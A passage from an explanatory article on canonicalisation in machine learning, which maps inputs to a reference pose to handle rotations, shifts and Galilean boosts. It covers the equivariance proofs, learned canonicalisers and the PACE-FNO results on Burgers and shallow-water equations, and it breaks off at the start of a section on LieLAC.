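# Canonicalisation: generalising across symmetry shifts by mapping inputs to a reference frame

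## Orbits, canonical forms and why a familiar input can look new

Canonicalisation is a method for making a machine-learning model behave consistently on inputs that differ only by a known transformation, such as a rotation or a shift of position. A separate procedure first estimates how the input is rotated or shifted relative to a standard pose and moves it into that pose. The model then makes its prediction. If the prediction has a direction or position, a last step transforms it back to match the original input. Hand-written rules for standardising images go back at least to the early 1990s, while more recent work learns the procedure from data.

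Canonicalisation addresses a failure that is easy to produce. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 three-dimensional models of objects in 40 classes, and a common test is to classify each object from a point cloud, a list of coordinates of points on its surface. The network introduced in *PointNet* (2016) classifies 85.9 per cent of the test objects correctly when the training and test objects all stand upright, rotated only about the vertical axis. With the same training but test objects in arbitrary orientations, its accuracy falls to 19.6 per cent. *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions* (Kaba, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) reprints these figures from earlier work and reports that PointNet with a small canonicalising network in front scores 79.9 per cent on upright objects and 79.6 per cent on arbitrarily rotated ones.

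Tipping a chair on its side changes its coordinates but not its shape. A network that works on raw coordinates has no built-in way to connect the two sets of coordinates, so it has to learn the same shape again in many orientations, as Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) explain in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*. Even the ReLU function, which most networks apply between layers to replace negative numbers with zero, can break the connection, because its effect depends on whether it comes before or after the rotation. A half turn sends the point (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and ReLU then gives (0, 0). Applying ReLU before the half turn gives (−1, −1).

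### Groups, orbits and symmetry shifts

A *group* is a set of transformations that includes the transformation "do nothing", an inverse for each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. For example, the rotations of the plane about the origin form a group. A *group action* is a rule for how each member g changes an input x, with the result written g · x. The group usually acts on outputs too, though not always in the same way. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, but its energy stays the same.

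The *orbit* of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into. For a point in the plane under rotation about the origin, the orbit is the circle through that point centred on the origin. The *stabiliser* of an input is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. The stabiliser of a non-square rectangle includes a half turn, and the stabiliser of the origin includes every rotation. For most inputs, the stabiliser contains only the transformation that does nothing.

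A function f is *equivariant* if transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly, so that f(g · x) = g · f(x) for every g and x. It is *invariant* if the output does not change, so that f(g · x) = f(x), which is the right property for a class label. Newton's second law is an equivariant function from forces to acceleration, because rotating all the forces on a body rotates its acceleration by the same angle.

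The failure on ModelNet40 occurs under a *symmetry shift*, a change between training and test data in which inputs move along their orbits while the task stays the same. *PACE-FNO* (Xu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from fluid simulation. A vortex moved elsewhere in a periodic domain obeys the same equation, but a model trained around its original position may treat it as a new input. Making the fluid more viscous would not be a symmetry shift, because no translation turns one fluid into the other. Some rotations also change the correct answer. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a digit classifier should not be invariant to half turns.

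Canonicalisation picks one member of each orbit to stand for the whole orbit. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) requires that the chosen member lie in the input's orbit and that every input in that orbit lead to the same choice. The chosen member is the *canonical form*, and the set of all canonical forms is the *canonical slice*. In the plane, a natural choice is the point where each circle crosses the positive horizontal axis. The slice is then a half-line, and a model that works only on the slice handles one number instead of two. *Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization* (2026) shows that a generative model of an invariant distribution, such as molecules in random orientations, only needs to learn the distribution on the slice, because randomly rotating each sample then recovers the full distribution.

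### The formula and its proof

Let f be the *predictor*, the learned model that does the actual task, and let c be the *canonicaliser*, which takes an input and returns the transformation that separates it from its canonical form. The combined model is

φ(x) = c(x) · f(c(x)⁻¹ · x)

Applying c(x)⁻¹ to x undoes the estimated transformation and gives the canonical form. The predictor f runs on that form, and c(x) then maps the prediction back to the frame of the original input, a step known as *frame restoration*. For an invariant task such as classification, this last step leaves the prediction unchanged.

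Kaba and colleagues require one thing of the canonicaliser, that it be equivariant itself: c(g · x) = g c(x). If the input turns by 30 degrees, the estimate must turn by 30 degrees. The combined model is then equivariant whatever the predictor is. To check this, put g · x into the formula:

φ(g · x) = c(g · x) · f(c(g · x)⁻¹ · g · x)

= g c(x) · f(c(x)⁻¹ g⁻¹ g · x)

= g · [c(x) · f(c(x)⁻¹ · x)] = g · φ(x)

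The g⁻¹ and g cancel in the input to the predictor f, so f receives the same canonical form as before, and the outer g transforms the answer. The argument holds for any f.

Canonicalisation still requires someone to build an equivariant function, the canonicaliser c. Kaba and colleagues argue that its task is much easier than the predictor's, so it can be small and crude. Their experiments support this. In a simulation of five charged particles, where the task is to predict future positions, their canonicaliser had about a twentieth as many parameters as the predictor. Together they reached a mean squared error of 0.0043, compared with 0.0107 for a similar graph neural network without a canonicaliser and 0.0071 for a well-known equivariant graph network.

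### Equal error along an orbit

Equivariance by itself says nothing about accuracy, since a model that always outputs zero is equivariant under rotation. What matters for a symmetry shift is how the error behaves, and this takes only one more step. Let f* be the true function, and suppose that f* is equivariant, that the canonicaliser is exact, and that the action on outputs preserves distances, as rotations and translations do. Write z = c(x)⁻¹ · x for the canonical form, so that x = c(x) · z. Then

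‖φ(x) − f*(x)‖ = ‖c(x) · f(z) − c(x) · f*(z)‖ = ‖f(z) − f*(z)‖

The right-hand side depends on x only through z, and z is the same for every point on an orbit. So the error at any point on the orbit equals the predictor's error at the one point where the orbit meets the slice.

A small example in the plane makes this concrete. Let the true function be the simplest equivariant one, which returns its input. Suppose that the predictor trained only on points near angle 0, where the second coordinate is close to zero, and ended up with the rule f(x, y) = (0.95x, 0.05x). Now the input (−1, 1.732) arrives, a point at distance 2 from the origin and at an angle of 120 degrees. Without canonicalisation the predictor returns (−0.95, −0.05), which is wrong by 1.78. With it, the steps are as follows:

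- The canonicaliser finds the angle of 120 degrees, and the inverse rotation takes the input to (2, 0).
- The predictor returns (1.9, 0.1) where the truth is (2, 0), an error of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.
- Rotation by 120 degrees takes the prediction to (−1.037, 1.595). The truth is (−1, 1.732), and the distance between the two is again 0.14.

Canonicalisation makes a predictor as accurate across an orbit as it is on the slice, so a predictor that is poor on the slice is equally poor elsewhere. Turning an input upright does not help if its orbit is unlike any in training, as with a type of furniture absent from the training data. The ModelNet40 results are consistent with this. With the canonicaliser, accuracy is about 80 per cent across orientations, six points below that of plain PointNet on upright objects. The upright pose probably carried useful information that the learned canonical pose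 did not fully replace.

Real canonicalisers make mistakes, and Xu and colleagues prove a more general bound that allows for them. In slightly simplified notation, the worst-case error is at most

K ε + K L ε_in + ε_out

Here ε is the predictor's worst error on the slice, K measures how much the action on outputs can stretch distances, and L measures how strongly the predictor reacts to changes in its input. ε_in is the distance between the canonicaliser's aligned input and the true canonical form, and ε_out is the error from restoring the output to the wrong frame. If the action preserves distances, K is 1, and if the alignment is exact, the last two terms vanish. When both hold, only ε remains, which is the worst-case form of the equal-error result.

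Suppose the canonicaliser in the plane example reports 110 degrees instead of 120. The error of the restored prediction rises from 0.14 to about 0.27. With L set to 1, the bound is 0.84, so it holds but is loose. It covers only inputs that the known transformations can produce from the training region.

How well canonicalisation works in practice depends on two conditions. First, the canonical forms must resemble the predictor's training data. A canonicaliser that turns every chair upside down is equally valid mathematically, but a predictor trained on upright chairs will then be wrong at every point of the orbit. Training the two parts together avoids this problem, but a predictor already trained on ordinary photographs needs canonical forms that match the orientation of those photographs. Second, the canonicaliser must itself work on unfamiliar inputs. It is the only part of the system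 that receives the object before its rotation is corrected, and if it is an ordinary network trained on upright objects, it may fail on the same rotated inputs that the predictor would have.

### From mental rotation to learned canonicalisers

The idea has a precedent in psychology. In experiments that began with Shepard and Metzler in 1971, people judged whether two pictures showed the same object in different orientations. Their response time grew in proportion to the angle between the two orientations, as if they were mentally rotating one of the objects. Kaba and colleagues take this as evidence that human vision uses something like canonicalisation, and say that machine learning researchers had paid less attention to this approach than to the alternatives.

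*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) introduced an influential early version of canonicalisation in deep learning. Its module contains a small localisation network that takes an image and outputs the parameters of a transformation, such as the six numbers that define an affine one (any mix of shift, rotation, scaling and shear). The module then resamples the image accordingly and passes it on. The system trains on class labels alone, and it learns to bring objects into a standard pose because that makes classification easier. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, the module cut the error of a convolutional network from 1.2 to 0.7 per cent. PointNet similarly uses a small network to predict an affine matrix, which it applies to the coordinates of every point in a point cloud.

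Neither design ensures that the estimate rotates with the input. A localisation network can learn this for the orientations in its training data and still fail on others, so the proof above does not apply. Kaba and colleagues describe both designs as closer to regularisers, which encourage a property without guaranteeing it. They instead make equivariance a strict requirement for the canonicaliser and give two general ways to meet it.

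In the *direct approach*, an equivariant network outputs the transformation. For point clouds, Kaba and colleagues use a network whose three output vectors rotate with the input. The Gram–Schmidt procedure then makes the vectors perpendicular and of unit length to form the rotation c(x). One linear layer followed by pooling did nearly as well as a two-layer network. Even untrained weights in this network gave 78.7 per cent accuracy on arbitrarily rotated ModelNet40 objects, because equivariance comes from the structure of the layers and training only improves the choice of pose.

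In the *optimisation approach*, the canonicaliser searches over transformations. An *energy* E gives every input a score that is meant to be lowest at the canonical form, and c(x) is the transformation g that minimises E(g⁻¹ · x). The energy can be any function, with no symmetry built in. This works because if the input turns by h, the candidate hg gets the score that g had before, so the minimum moves with the input. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) gives the general rule that either the canonicaliser or its scoring function has to be equivariant. Scoring every candidate with one fixed energy is an easy way to make the scoring function equivariant.

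The canonical form is well defined only if the score has a unique minimum, apart from symmetries of the input itself. A generic score may reach its minimum at several unrelated transformations (*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, 2026). The search can also stop somewhere other than the minimum.

Kaba and colleagues compared the two approaches on Rotated MNIST, a set of randomly rotated handwritten digits:

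| Classifier | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 4.90 |
| The same, trained on extra rotated copies | 3.30 |
| Canonicaliser with untrained weights, 4 rotations | 3.91 |
| Fixed rule (principal axis of the digit) | 3.35 |
| Energy minimisation | 3.35 |
| Learned direct canonicaliser, 4 rotations | 2.41 |
| Learned direct canonicaliser, 64 rotations | 1.99 |
| Equivariant network, 4 rotations | 2.28 |
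| Equivariant network, 64 rotations | 2.28 |

Energy minimisation did worse than the learned direct canonicaliser because gradient descent got stuck in flat regions of the energy. The training digits are rotated as well, so the table shows how well each method uses its data. The ModelNet40 test is better evidence on symmetry shifts. A canonicaliser that varies during training also exposes the predictor to varied poses, which alone might explain the gain. To test this, Kaba and colleagues froze a trained canonicaliser and trained a new predictor on its outputs from scratch. The error was 2.05 per cent, almost as good as joint training, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the canonical poses themselves.

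### Inputs that are symmetric themselves

For some inputs, the canonicaliser c cannot be strictly equivariant. If x is a rectangle and r is a half turn, then r · x = x, so c(r · x) = c(x). Equivariance also requires c(r · x) = r c(x). Both can hold only if r is the identity, which a half turn is not. A plain rectangle looks the same upside down, so there is no way to tell which way up it is.

Kaba and colleagues therefore ask for *relaxed equivariance*: c(g · x) = g s c(x), where s may be any member of the stabiliser of x. The canonicaliser may return either of the two orientations of the rectangle. The canonical form is unaffected, because

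c(g · x)⁻¹ · g · x = c(x)⁻¹ s⁻¹ g⁻¹ g · x = c(x)⁻¹ s⁻¹ · x = c(x)⁻¹ · x

where the last step holds because s⁻¹ leaves x unchanged. The equal-error result survives as well, since its derivation needs only the same canonical form z and a transformation that takes z back to x.

For a symmetric input, the output is fixed only up to a symmetry of that input. This makes no difference to a class label, and Kaba and colleagues count it as an advantage when the output has a direction. A strictly equivariant function must give a symmetric output for a symmetric input, so it cannot draw an arrow out of only one end of a rectangle or assign different charges to two interchangeable atoms in a molecule. A model with relaxed equivariance can pick one of the equally good answers. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the ambiguity by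 defining canonicalisation as a choice of canonical form rather than of transformation, so two transformations that lead to the same form count as one. Inputs that are almost symmetric are harder to deal with, because a tiny change in the input can change the canonical form abruptly.

### Sharing the work with the predictor

The canonicaliser need not handle the whole group. A convolutional network is already approximately equivariant to translations, so an image canonicaliser can ignore position and estimate only the rotation. Kaba and colleagues prove that this *partial canonicalisation* keeps the combined model equivariant to all of G if the predictor is equivariant to a smaller group K inside G. The canonicaliser may then be wrong by any member k of K, so that c(g · x) = g c(x) k. This error transforms the predictor's input by k⁻¹. Because the predictor is equivariant to K, its output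 is also transformed by k⁻¹, which cancels the k applied to that output afterwards. The canonicaliser must handle all of G when K contains only the identity, but any canonicaliser will do when K is all of G, because the predictor is then fully equivariant.

They also prove a universality result. If the canonicaliser is continuous and the predictor can approximate every continuous K-equivariant function, then the combination can approximate every continuous G-equivariant function to any accuracy on any closed and bounded set of inputs. When K contains only the "do nothing" transformation, an ordinary multilayer perceptron is enough as the predictor. The result does not depend on the canonicaliser's expressive power, which supports keeping it small. The continuity assumption is restrictive, though, because for some groups and inputs no continuous canonicaliser exists.

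### The alternatives

There are three main alternatives to canonicalisation. *Equivariant architectures* constrain every layer so that the whole network respects the symmetry exactly, but Lippmann and Hamprecht note that the specialised layers often run slowly on current hardware and can be hard to train. *Data augmentation* trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data so that it learns the symmetry. It needs no change to the network but gives only approximate equivariance. *Group averaging* runs the model on all transformed copies of an input, undoes each transformation on the outputs and averages them. This is exact but can take a lot of computation, because even a set of ten points has 3,628,800 orderings. *Frame averaging* reduces the computation by averaging over a frame, a small subset of the group that depends on the input. A canonicaliser amounts to a frame with one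 member.

Canonicalisation adds little computing time because the network processes only one member of each input's orbit. On the ModelNet40 test set, Kaba and colleagues measured 18 seconds for plain PointNet, 20 seconds with a canonicaliser in front, and 30 seconds for a version rebuilt from equivariant layers.

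## Fluid flows seen from a shifted or moving frame

A fluid obeys the same equations wherever it sits in a periodic domain, and whether the observer stands still or moves at constant velocity. A researcher can therefore create a symmetry shift of any size and still know the right answer. Xu and colleagues use this setting to test PACE-FNO, a canonicalisation method for networks that predict flows. Unlike a rotated chair, a flow seen from a moving frame drifts as it evolves, so the transformation that restores the output differs from the one the canonicaliser undoes on the input.

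### Neural operators and the Fourier layer

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates how a quantity such as velocity changes over time to how it varies over space. A conventional solver advances the flow in many small time steps. A *neural operator* is a network that learns a map from one function to another, for example from the starting velocity field to the field at a later time T. Training requires many solved examples, but afterwards one pass through the network replaces all the time steps. Helwig, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Group Equivariant Fourier Neural Operators for Partial Differential Equations*, point out that the training is worthwhile when someone needs to solve the same PDE repeatedly from different starting fields.

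The *Fourier Neural Operator* (FNO) is a widely used design. In the account given in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), a small network first lifts the value at each point to a longer list of numbers. Several Fourier layers then process these lists, and a last small network turns them back into the physical quantity. One Fourier layer computes

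v_next(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹[R · F(v)](x) )

The Fourier transform F writes the field as a sum of waves. R is a set of learned weights for the lowest-frequency waves, and the layer discards the other waves. F⁻¹ turns the result back into a field. W is a learned matrix that acts on each point separately, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU. Multiplying by R in Fourier space is equivalent to a convolution over the whole domain, in which the influence of one point on another depends only on their relative position. Because the weights in R apply to waves rather than grid points, an FNO trained on a coarse grid also runs on a finer one.

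### Why shifted and moving fields cause errors

In theory, this design already handles shifted fields. Moving a field by s along a periodic domain of length 1 multiplies its k-th Fourier coefficient by e^(−2πiks). The Fourier layer multiplies the same coefficient by R(k), and the order of the two multiplications doesn't matter. W and σ act the same way at every point, so they also commute with shifts. *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2023) calls the FNO "trivially translation-equivariant" for this reason.

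Implementations often lose translation equivariance at the first step, because they append the coordinates of each grid point to the input. If a velocity peak at x = 0.5 shifts by 0.3, the network receives the same peak value paired with 0.8 instead of 0.5, and nothing makes it treat the two pairs alike. Helwig and colleagues acknowledge that position inputs leave their networks only approximately translation-equivariant, but keep these inputs because both a standard FNO and their own model predict more accurately with them. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) uses grid coordinates deliberately, to loosen the symmetry of networks that would otherwise obey it strictly. The grid itself is a smaller source of error. According to the analysis in *NEOPIC* (2026), a neural operator for plasma simulation, grid-based layers can at best be equivariant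 to shifts by whole grid steps.

A network can also learn translation equivariance from its data. In *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators*, Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional UNet and a vision transformer to predict compressible flows. They did not add shifted copies to the training data or build exact equivariance into the networks. When they shifted the test inputs, the outputs of both networks shifted to match, with a median error of about one per cent or less. A training step on one flow also usually reduced the error on a shifted copy of it. The networks learned rotations and reflections less well. In a second dataset, the starting fields were symmetric under only four of the eight rotations and reflections of a square, and the networks learned only those four. Whether a shift causes problems therefore depends on the network and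 on how varied its training data are. The two-dimensional training fields that Xu and colleagues use are centred and aligned, which makes the symmetry hard to learn.

A moving frame is harder to handle than a shifted one. Take Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the velocity and ν the viscosity. The second term describes how the fluid carries its own velocity along, so that fast parts catch up with slow ones and the wave steepens. Viscosity smooths the wave out again. If u(x, t) solves this equation, then so does

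w(x, t) = u(x − s − bt, t) + b

for any shift s and velocity offset b. Differentiating shows why. The time derivative of w contains an extra −b ∂u/∂x, because the pattern drifts. The term w ∂w/∂x contains an extra +b ∂u/∂x, because every velocity is higher by b. The two cancel. This is *Galilean symmetry*, and the change of frame is called a *boost*.

Setting t to 0 and then to T gives the input and output transformations. Both raise the field by b, but the starting field moves by s and the final field by s + bT. With a shift of 0.3, a velocity offset of 0.5 and a horizon of 1, the output moves by 0.8 and rises by 0.5.

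Even a perfectly translation-equivariant FNO has no built-in way to produce the extra movement. In Fourier space, moving the output by bT means multiplying its k-th coefficient by e^(−2πikbT), a factor that depends on the mean velocity of the input. The weights R(k) are the same for every input, so only the nonlinear functions between the layers can make the movement depend on the mean. The network has to learn this dependence from examples with different means, and there are none if every training field has a mean of zero.

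Xu and colleagues do not say whether their FNO receives grid coordinates, and their Burgers and shallow-water tests always combine a shift with a boost. Their results therefore do not show how much of the plain FNO's error comes from the shift and how much from the boost, though the boost alone would be enough to cause large errors.

### Removing the motion and restoring it

PACE-FNO leaves the FNO unchanged and puts a canonicaliser around it. For the example above, where the input is u₀(x − 0.3) + 0.5 on a domain of length 1, the steps are as follows:

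1. PACE-FNO averages the velocity over the domain. The canonical fields have no background motion, so the average, 0.5, is the velocity offset. It subtracts this from the field.
2. A small network, the estimator, takes the centred field and returns the shift, ideally 0.3.
3. PACE-FNO moves the field back by 0.3. It does this by multiplying the Fourier coefficients by the matching factors, which avoids the blurring that interpolation between grid points would cause.
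4. The FNO predicts the final field in the canonical frame.
5. PACE-FNO moves the prediction forward by 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 and adds 0.5.

Reusing the input shift of 0.3 in the last step would misplace the prediction by half the domain. The peaks of the longest wave would then lie where its troughs should be, an error of 200 per cent.

The general formula for canonicalisation still applies, because it allows a group to act differently on inputs and outputs. Here the pair (s, b) acts on the output as (s + bT, b). Applying two such transformations in turn adds their shifts and offsets on both inputs and outputs, so this is a group action and the proof of equivariance still holds. The output action also preserves distances between fields, since two fields given the same shift and offset stay equally far apart.

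Someone has to derive a separate rule for each equation. In the two-dimensional version of Burgers' equation that Xu and colleagues use, u is a single number at each point and drives motion along both axes, so an offset b moves the output by bT along each axis. The shallow-water equations describe the height h and momentum m of a thin layer of water. A boost by velocity V leaves the height unchanged and adds hV to the momentum, so PACE-FNO averages m/h to find the background velocity and moves the output by an extra VT. The method also assumes that the symmetry group is known in advance.

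### Training the estimator and refining its answer

In each training step, Xu and colleagues draw a small random shift and velocity offset. They apply them to a canonical starting field, and apply the matching output transformation to its known solution. The estimator and the FNO then train together on three losses:

- The *field loss* is the relative error between the restored prediction and the transformed solution. An additional term compares the gradients of the two fields, which penalises errors in steep fronts.
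- The *equivariance loss* is the squared difference between the estimated transformation and the true one, both written as matrices.
- The *anchor loss* is the squared difference between their coordinates, such as the estimated and the true shift. Its weight falls as training goes on, and the one-dimensional Burgers model does without it.

PACE-FNO uses the true shift and offset only to build training pairs and compute these losses. At test time it receives only the field.

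The estimator learns to follow shifts from examples, whereas Kaba and colleagues build equivariance into the layers of their canonicaliser. Training does not guarantee that the estimate moves by exactly the same amount as the field, so PACE-FNO is equivariant only to the extent that its estimator is accurate. The velocity offset is different because, on clean data, adding an offset b of any size to a field raises its mean by exactly b.

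An optional refinement at test time is meant to correct the remaining error in the estimated shift. If the estimator has found the whole shift, running it again on the pulled-back field should give zero. An optimiser therefore adjusts the shift to lower an energy, defined as the squared size of this second estimate, while all network weights stay frozen. It takes 20 steps for one-dimensional Burgers, 50 for two-dimensional Burgers and 80 for shallow water.

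The refinement improves accuracy little in these tests. It lowers the error from 0.0267 to 0.0259 on one-dimensional Burgers, while the time for a pass through the test set rises from 0.53 to 5.46 seconds. On two-dimensional Burgers the error falls further, from 0.0755 to 0.0640, but the time rises from 0.14 to 4.43 seconds. On shallow water the error does not improve. One reason may be that the energy is computed from the same estimator whose mistakes the refinement is meant to correct. If the estimator wrongly returns zero for a misaligned field, the energy is also zero and the optimiser makes no correction. Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for the refinement excludes this case by assuming that every zero of the energy is a correct alignment.

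### What a misalignment costs

The error bound quoted earlier, K ε + K L ε_in + ε_out, comes from splitting the path from prediction to truth into three stretches. Let z be the true canonical form, z̃ the field that the canonicaliser actually produces, and f* the true solution operator. Let ĝ be the estimated output transformation and g the correct one. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most

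‖ĝ · f(z̃) − ĝ · f(z)‖ + ‖ĝ · f(z) − ĝ · f*(z)‖ + ‖ĝ · f*(z) − g · f*(z)‖

The first part is the effect of giving the FNO a misaligned field, and is at most K L ε_in. The second part is the FNO's own error on correctly aligned fields, and is at most K ε. The third part, ε_out, is the error from putting even a perfect solution in the wrong place. The stretching factor K is 1 for shifts and boosts.

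ε_out can be large even when the displacement looks small. If a sine wave with k periods across the domain ends up displaced by δ, its relative error is 2 sin(πkδ). A final displacement error of 0.02 of the domain costs about 13 per cent on the lowest wave and 62 per cent on the fifth. Sharp features, which consist of many high waves, suffer most. The displacement at the end is the error in the shift plus T times the error in the velocity, so a mistake in the velocity matters more the further ahead the model predicts.

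The bound describes the worst case, and the two alignment errors can partly cancel. Suppose the estimator returns 0.28 when the shift is 0.30. The pulled-back field is then still 0.02 too far along, and a translation-equivariant FNO carries this offset through to its prediction. Restoration shifts the prediction by 0.28, which brings the total to the correct 0.30, the same cancellation as in partial canonicalisation. An FNO without grid coordinates should therefore hardly need the shift estimate, at least for fields that the grid resolves well, though it would still need the velocity correction.

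### Results on Burgers' equation and shallow water

Xu and colleagues train each model on 1,000 starting fields and test it on 200 others. The main baseline is an FNO with the same architecture and optimiser settings, trained on transformed copies of the data. The test fields are shifted and boosted by more than these copies, and their grids are twice as fine in each direction. Another baseline is G-FNO, the equivariant network of Helwig and colleagues. The table gives the mean relative error over three training runs. A model that always predicts zero would score 1.

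| Model | 1-D Burgers | 2-D Burgers | Shallow water |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 1.0352 | 0.6137 | 0.7260 |
| FNO with augmentation | 0.3222 | 0.2035 | 0.5136 |
| G-FNO | 1.0244 | 1.0131 | 0.7593 |
| PACE-FNO, no refinement | 0.0267 | 0.0755 | 0.1069 |

Compared with the augmented FNO, PACE-FNO reduces the error by a factor of 12 on one-dimensional Burgers, 2.7 on two-dimensional Burgers and 4.8 on shallow water. Prediction takes longer than with a plain FNO, but at most about twice as long. Training also takes longer, and on shallow water each pass through the data takes nearly four times as long.

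On in-distribution test data, PACE-FNO has a lower error than the augmented FNO on shallow water (0.0491 against 0.0769) but a higher one on two-dimensional Burgers (0.0393 against 0.0261). On one-dimensional Burgers its error is 0.0623, close to the plain FNO's 0.0662 and more than twice the augmented FNO's 0.0293. Augmentation would therefore be the better choice for Burgers flows that already lie in the familiar frame.

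On one-dimensional Burgers, PACE-FNO has a lower error on shifted fields (0.0267) than on familiar ones (0.0623). Most of the difference is probably because the table reports relative errors, which are divided by the size of the target field. A velocity offset makes the target larger without making its waves harder to predict. With exact canonicalisation, the absolute errors would be equal.

A second measure avoids the problem by subtracting the means before comparing the fields. Xu and colleagues report it for two-dimensional Burgers without the change of grid. Subtracting the means raises the error of PACE-FNO from 0.059 to 0.171 and the error of the augmented FNO from 0.181 to 0.751, so the advantage of canonicalisation grows from a factor of about three to more than four. But 0.171 is more than four times the in-distribution error of 0.0393, so PACE-FNO is far from equally accurate along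 the orbit. Displacing the lowest wave by less than three per cent of the domain would be enough to cause an error of 0.171 in that wave.

### Controls, ablations and imperfect observations

PACE-FNO has an extra network and extra training signals, either of which might improve the FNO without any change of frame. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained an FNO alongside the same kind of estimator but did not use the estimate to move the field. Its error on the two-dimensional Burgers equation was 0.660, about the same as the plain FNO's 0.640. PACE-FNO's error was 0.059, so the improvement clearly comes from the change of frame.

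Switching off the transformations in a trained PACE-FNO supports the same conclusion. The error returns to 1.04 on one-dimensional Burgers, 1.01 on two-dimensional Burgers and 0.72 on shallow water.

The finer ablations are harder to interpret. One variant lacks what Xu and colleagues call the full Lie generator, some part of the description of the transformation that they do not specify. On two-dimensional Burgers its error is 0.548, against 0.064 for the full method with refinement, and on shallow water it becomes unstable, with errors in the tens of thousands. But on one-dimensional Burgers it beats the full method, with 0.0193 against 0.0260, and its in-distribution error is also lower. Removing the structured spatial generator instead makes almost no difference on two-dimensional Burgers (0.0666 against 0.0640) or shallow water (0.1008 against 0.1071). Part of the method therefore seems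 unnecessary, at least for the simpler problems.

The first version of the experiments assumed clean and complete observations, but later tests on two-dimensional Burgers add noise or remove data. With noise at a level of 0.10, the error of PACE-FNO stays at 0.059, but the other models do not get worse either, so the test is not very demanding. An FNO discards high frequencies, where much of the noise may lie. Missing data have a larger effect. Removing a random half of the observations raises the error of PACE-FNO to 0.240, compared with 0.303 for the augmented FNO. When the missing half follows a structured pattern, the errors are 0.324 and 0.356, and the advantage of PACE-FNO shrinks from a factor of three to about 10 per cent, perhaps because the model now has to estimate both the average velocity and the shift from half a field.

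### How much the baselines could have learned

The comparison with augmentation depends heavily on the range of the transformed copies. For training on one-dimensional Burgers, Xu and colleagues drew shifts of up to 0.1 of the domain and velocity offsets of up to 0.2 in either direction. The offsets went up to 0.5 for two-dimensional Burgers, and the shallow-water copies had background velocities of up to 0.2 along each axis. The test transformations go beyond the training range in all three problems, though the paper does not say how far for the two Burgers problems. An augmented FNO therefore has to extrapolate from slow drifts to faster ones. PACE-FNO computes the drift from the momentum and the height, using a formula that is as accurate for fast drifts as for slow ones.

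Canonicalisation has an advantage here because it can use known physics instead of extrapolating. But someone who expected faster drifts would augment the training data to cover them, and the tests do not show how an FNO trained that way would compare.

The results also do not separate the effect of the formula from that of the learned estimator. A natural baseline would subtract the mean velocity, run an ordinary FNO, and move the output by bT, without an estimator. Xu and colleagues describe no such baseline. It would be especially useful on one-dimensional Burgers, where the starting fields are random. If their statistics are the same at every position, a shifted field is just as typical as an unshifted one, so the estimator would have no special position to find and all the difficulty would lie in the boost. The ablation that beats the full method on this problem is consistent with this,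 but its description is too vague for a firm conclusion.

G-FNO was at a similar disadvantage. Helwig and colleagues built it to be equivariant to shifts by grid steps, quarter turns and, in one version, reflections, but not to boosts. Its Fourier layers store each learned filter in several orientations, which works because rotating a field rotates its Fourier transform in the same way. Its input also includes each point's distance from the centre of the grid, which preserves the equivariance to rotations but makes the equivariance to shifts only approximate. Its errors above 1 on Burgers are therefore weak evidence about how a network whose built-in symmetries match the test would perform. G-FNO was the most accurate model on shallow-water flows in the familiar frame, with an error of 0.0307.

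### Other predictors and longer forecasts

The canonicaliser changes only the predictor's input and output, so it should work with other networks too. Xu and colleagues applied it to three. On two-dimensional Burgers, MambaGalerkin, a neural operator with 4.9 million parameters, has an error of 0.731 on shifted and boosted fields, or 0.325 with augmentation. Adding the canonicaliser, which has 0.3 million parameters, gives an error of 0.042, lower than PACE-FNO's on the same problem.

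The other two cases are weaker. The error of a vision transformer called CViT falls from 0.780 to 0.153 on shifted fields, but its in-distribution error rises from 0.088 to 0.190 and varies widely between training runs. On shallow water, the error of a network called Transolver falls only from 0.780 to 0.339. Neither comparison includes a version of the network trained with augmentation, so part of the gain may come from training on transformed copies.

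Rotating a ball is also an exact symmetry, and Xu and colleagues use it to test Transolver on Poisson's equation in three dimensions. For inputs rotated by 90 degrees, the canonicaliser lowers the error from 0.300 to 0.182, which is still ten times the in-distribution error of 0.018. This suggests that the estimator is much less reliable for large rotations than for shifts. A separate problem is that the symmetry holds only approximately in tests on rotated flows in a square domain, tissue images and weather data.

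The equal-error property is clearer in long forecasts. The test uses the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves, and feeds each prediction back into the model for 300 steps. Averaged over the run, PACE-FNO has a mean-centred error of 0.359 both in the familiar frame and under the shift. The plain FNO's error rises from 0.388 to 0.986. The augmented FNO's errors are nearly equal, at 0.457 and 0.470, but higher than PACE-FNO's. By the last step, the error of PACE-FNO has reached 0.82, because canonicalisation does not stop errors from growing in a chaotic system.

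Canonicalisation may also reduce how much training data a model needs. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes water waves, Xu and colleagues trained models on only 512 examples and tested them in the familiar frame. The normalised squared error was 0.0130 for a plain FNO, 0.0053 for an augmented one and 0.0047 for a smaller PACE-FNO. But a PACE-FNO as large as the augmented FNO had an error of 0.0061, so canonicalisation did not beat augmentation at equal size.

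### LieLAC: a new search for every input

*Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2024) instead uses optimisation to canonicalise inputs. Its method, LieLAC, starts from several initial guesses and searches for the transformation that minimises an energy, which is low for fields that resemble the training data. The search needs only the *generators* of the group, which describe its infinitesimally small transformations. This matters for PDEs because many have symmetries for which nobody has built an equivariant network.

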